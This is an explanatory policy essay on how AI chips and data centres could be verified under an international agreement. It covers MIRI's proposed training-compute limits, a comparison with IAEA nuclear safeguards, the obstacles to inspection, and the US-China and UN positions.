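In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI projects. The agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and they thought tracking compute and energy use could help. The next month the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he favoured the idea but that only member states could create such an agency. A UN advisory body considered the question in 2024 but did not recommend creating one immediately. The General Assembly has since set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, neither of which carries out inspections.

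An international chip registry would be more modest. Its staff could compare a sale that Taiwan reported with an arrival that Malaysia reported, without having to judge which AI models are dangerous. Such comparisons would have exposed the gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures within months.

The most detailed draft goes much further. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead a coalition under these main rules:

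- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Developers must declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and let inspectors monitor them.
- Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility.
- Inspectors follow new AI chips from the factory to such a facility.
- Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.
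- Members may take escalating action against a state that endangers the agreement.

The 16-chip limit follows from the limit on training. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 16 H100s would need this long to perform 10^24 operations:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 158 million seconds, or five years

To finish the run in 100 days, a developer would need about 290 H100s, which would fill 37 ordinary servers or 19 secretly linked clusters just under the limit. That is about 0.002% of the world's stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and no chip registry could be complete enough to rule out such a run by itself. The draft therefore also relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and limits on research.

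The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would limit training runs to less than a hundredth of the size of today's largest. Every leading AI company would have to stop training models above that limit, a far greater sacrifice than reporting where its chips are. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. A government that rejected the training limit could still accept the rules on chip locations.

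### How nuclear safeguards compare

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined the record of nuclear inspections to see whether something similar could work for AI. He concluded that governments could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear arms control has managed, if they prepared in time.

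| | Nuclear safeguards | An AI chip agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Individual chips and their computing power |
| Who inspects | About 280 IAEA inspectors | An international agency, or each rival's own inspectors |
| How they detect a loss | Measurements, seals, cameras and samples | Chip identities, location checks and random visits |
| What states receive | Civilian nuclear technology and assurance about their neighbours | Possibly access to chips, and assurance about their rivals |

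The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. That amount has hardly changed in decades, but the equivalent number of chips falls every year as training methods improve. If a dangerous model takes 290,000 H100s to train today and the compute needed falls threefold a year, about 32,000 would be enough in two years. Inspectors who accepted losing track of 100,000 chips this year would then be missing enough to train three such models.

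A chip agreement could use inspectors from an international agency or have countries inspect each other. IAEA inspectors are international civil servants, and a state can refuse individuals it distrusts. Under the treaties that limited American and Russian missiles, each country sent its own inspectors to the other. Small host countries would probably prefer an agency, while the United States and China might trust only their own people to check each other.

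**How they detect a loss.** At a nuclear plant, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for over a period:

Unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is rarely zero, because nobody can measure liquids and powders perfectly. If a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Chips are easier to account for because they can be counted individually, and an inspector with a reliable list can establish exactly which ones are missing.

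Undeclared stock is harder to find, whether it is nuclear material or chips. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA inspected its declared sites, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then gained wider powers to visit undeclared sites and take samples, since tiny particles of enriched uranium can remain on surfaces for years. Chips leave no such trace when their owner moves them. Inspectors would have to look for heat and power use, which would reveal a site like Horinger but not a few servers in an office basement.

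Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to build bombs. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate on disarmament. The same exchange could work for Malaysia or Saudi Arabia, which need foreign chips and have already accepted conditions to get them. It is a poorer model for the United States and China, because the treaty does not oblige nuclear powers to put their military material under safeguards. A chip agreement would achieve little unless these two countries, which have most of the compute, opened their data centres to inspection.

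Baker recommends developing ways to check hardware at an acceptable price without revealing secrets. He also recommends starting an incomplete system early, with legal powers that governments could extend quickly after a shock. His advice draws partly on the history of the IAEA, which could add to its powers after 1991 because it already had inspectors, procedures and members.

### What stands in the way

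Each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. The United States did use UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to gather intelligence for its own purposes. Agreements can also collapse. American and Russian inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. China has never accepted limits on its nuclear arsenal like those in New START.

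Companies would worry about commercial secrets. West Germany and Japan raised the same objection to nuclear inspections in the 1960s, because the nuclear powers' own industries would be exempt. President Lyndon Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to let the IAEA inspect American civilian nuclear plants too. A similar offer for American data centres would place some burden on AI companies, but an inspector can check a chip's identity without seeing the model running on it. Checking what the chip has computed is much more intrusive, and Baker thinks the methods for this need more work.

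Military data centres may be the hardest problem. Both governments would want to exempt them, and 2% of the world's AI compute is enough for a training run of 10^27 operations. Even an exemption that small would leave each side free to carry out the run the other most feared. Governments could cap the number of exempt chips, but enforcing the cap would require counting them.

Inspectors would also have trouble accounting for chips that already exist. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The IAEA then spent years comparing the country's declared uranium with old operating records to judge whether it had declared everything. Inspectors could similarly compare declared chips with the sales records of TSMC and Nvidia, but those records don't show where smuggled chips went, and only China knows what its factories have made.

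### Why a rival might still agree

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China share an interest in keeping AI chips from terrorists and rogue states, so they could similarly support a registry for other countries' chips long before either opened its own data centres to inspectors.

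Information about a rival is also useful in itself. The highest American estimate of Horinger's capacity is four times the lowest. A military planner seeing that range may prepare for the high end and ask for more chips, and Chinese planners presumably reason the same way about American sites. If each side reported its largest data centres and let the other confirm the figures, both might feel less pressure to race. But a government that is behind may prefer to hide how far behind it is, and one that is ahead may not want any limit.

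The United States could also offer China chips in exchange for inspections. China has restricted purchases of the H200 that the United States had already approved, which suggests that it would not concede much for chips at present. It might be more interested in relief from the controls on chipmaking machines, because those controls limit its own industry. That would be a large concession for the United States, and the MATCH Act would make it harder to offer.

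In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no way to verify compliance, and both militaries probably intended to keep humans in control anyway. Still, it suggests that the two governments can agree on a narrow danger when they give up little by complying.

### China's position and the UN's deadline

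China says it wants international rules for AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports testing and assessing AI for risks, and supports a larger role for developing countries and the United Nations. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that disrupt the AI supply chain. In July 2025 China published an action plan for AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. These documents do not propose counting chips or inspecting data centres.

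Chinese officials treat chip controls as a separate trade issue. In June 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson said that the United States had abused export controls and harmed the semiconductor supply chain, according to Bloomberg Tax's *China Says US Harms Global Semiconductor Supply Chain Stability* (2026). China would therefore object to a registry run by American export officials for the same reason it objects to the controls. It might be more open to a UN body in which it had an equal vote, if the registry recorded chips without deciding who could buy them. It has not said so, and its suspicion of location checks on Nvidia's chips suggests that it would also examine the technology closely.

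On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot impose one, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. A year is also a short time to set up anything that involves inspectors. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in December 1953, the IAEA opened in 1957, and its members did not settle the standard terms for inspecting a country's entire civilian nuclear programme until 1971.
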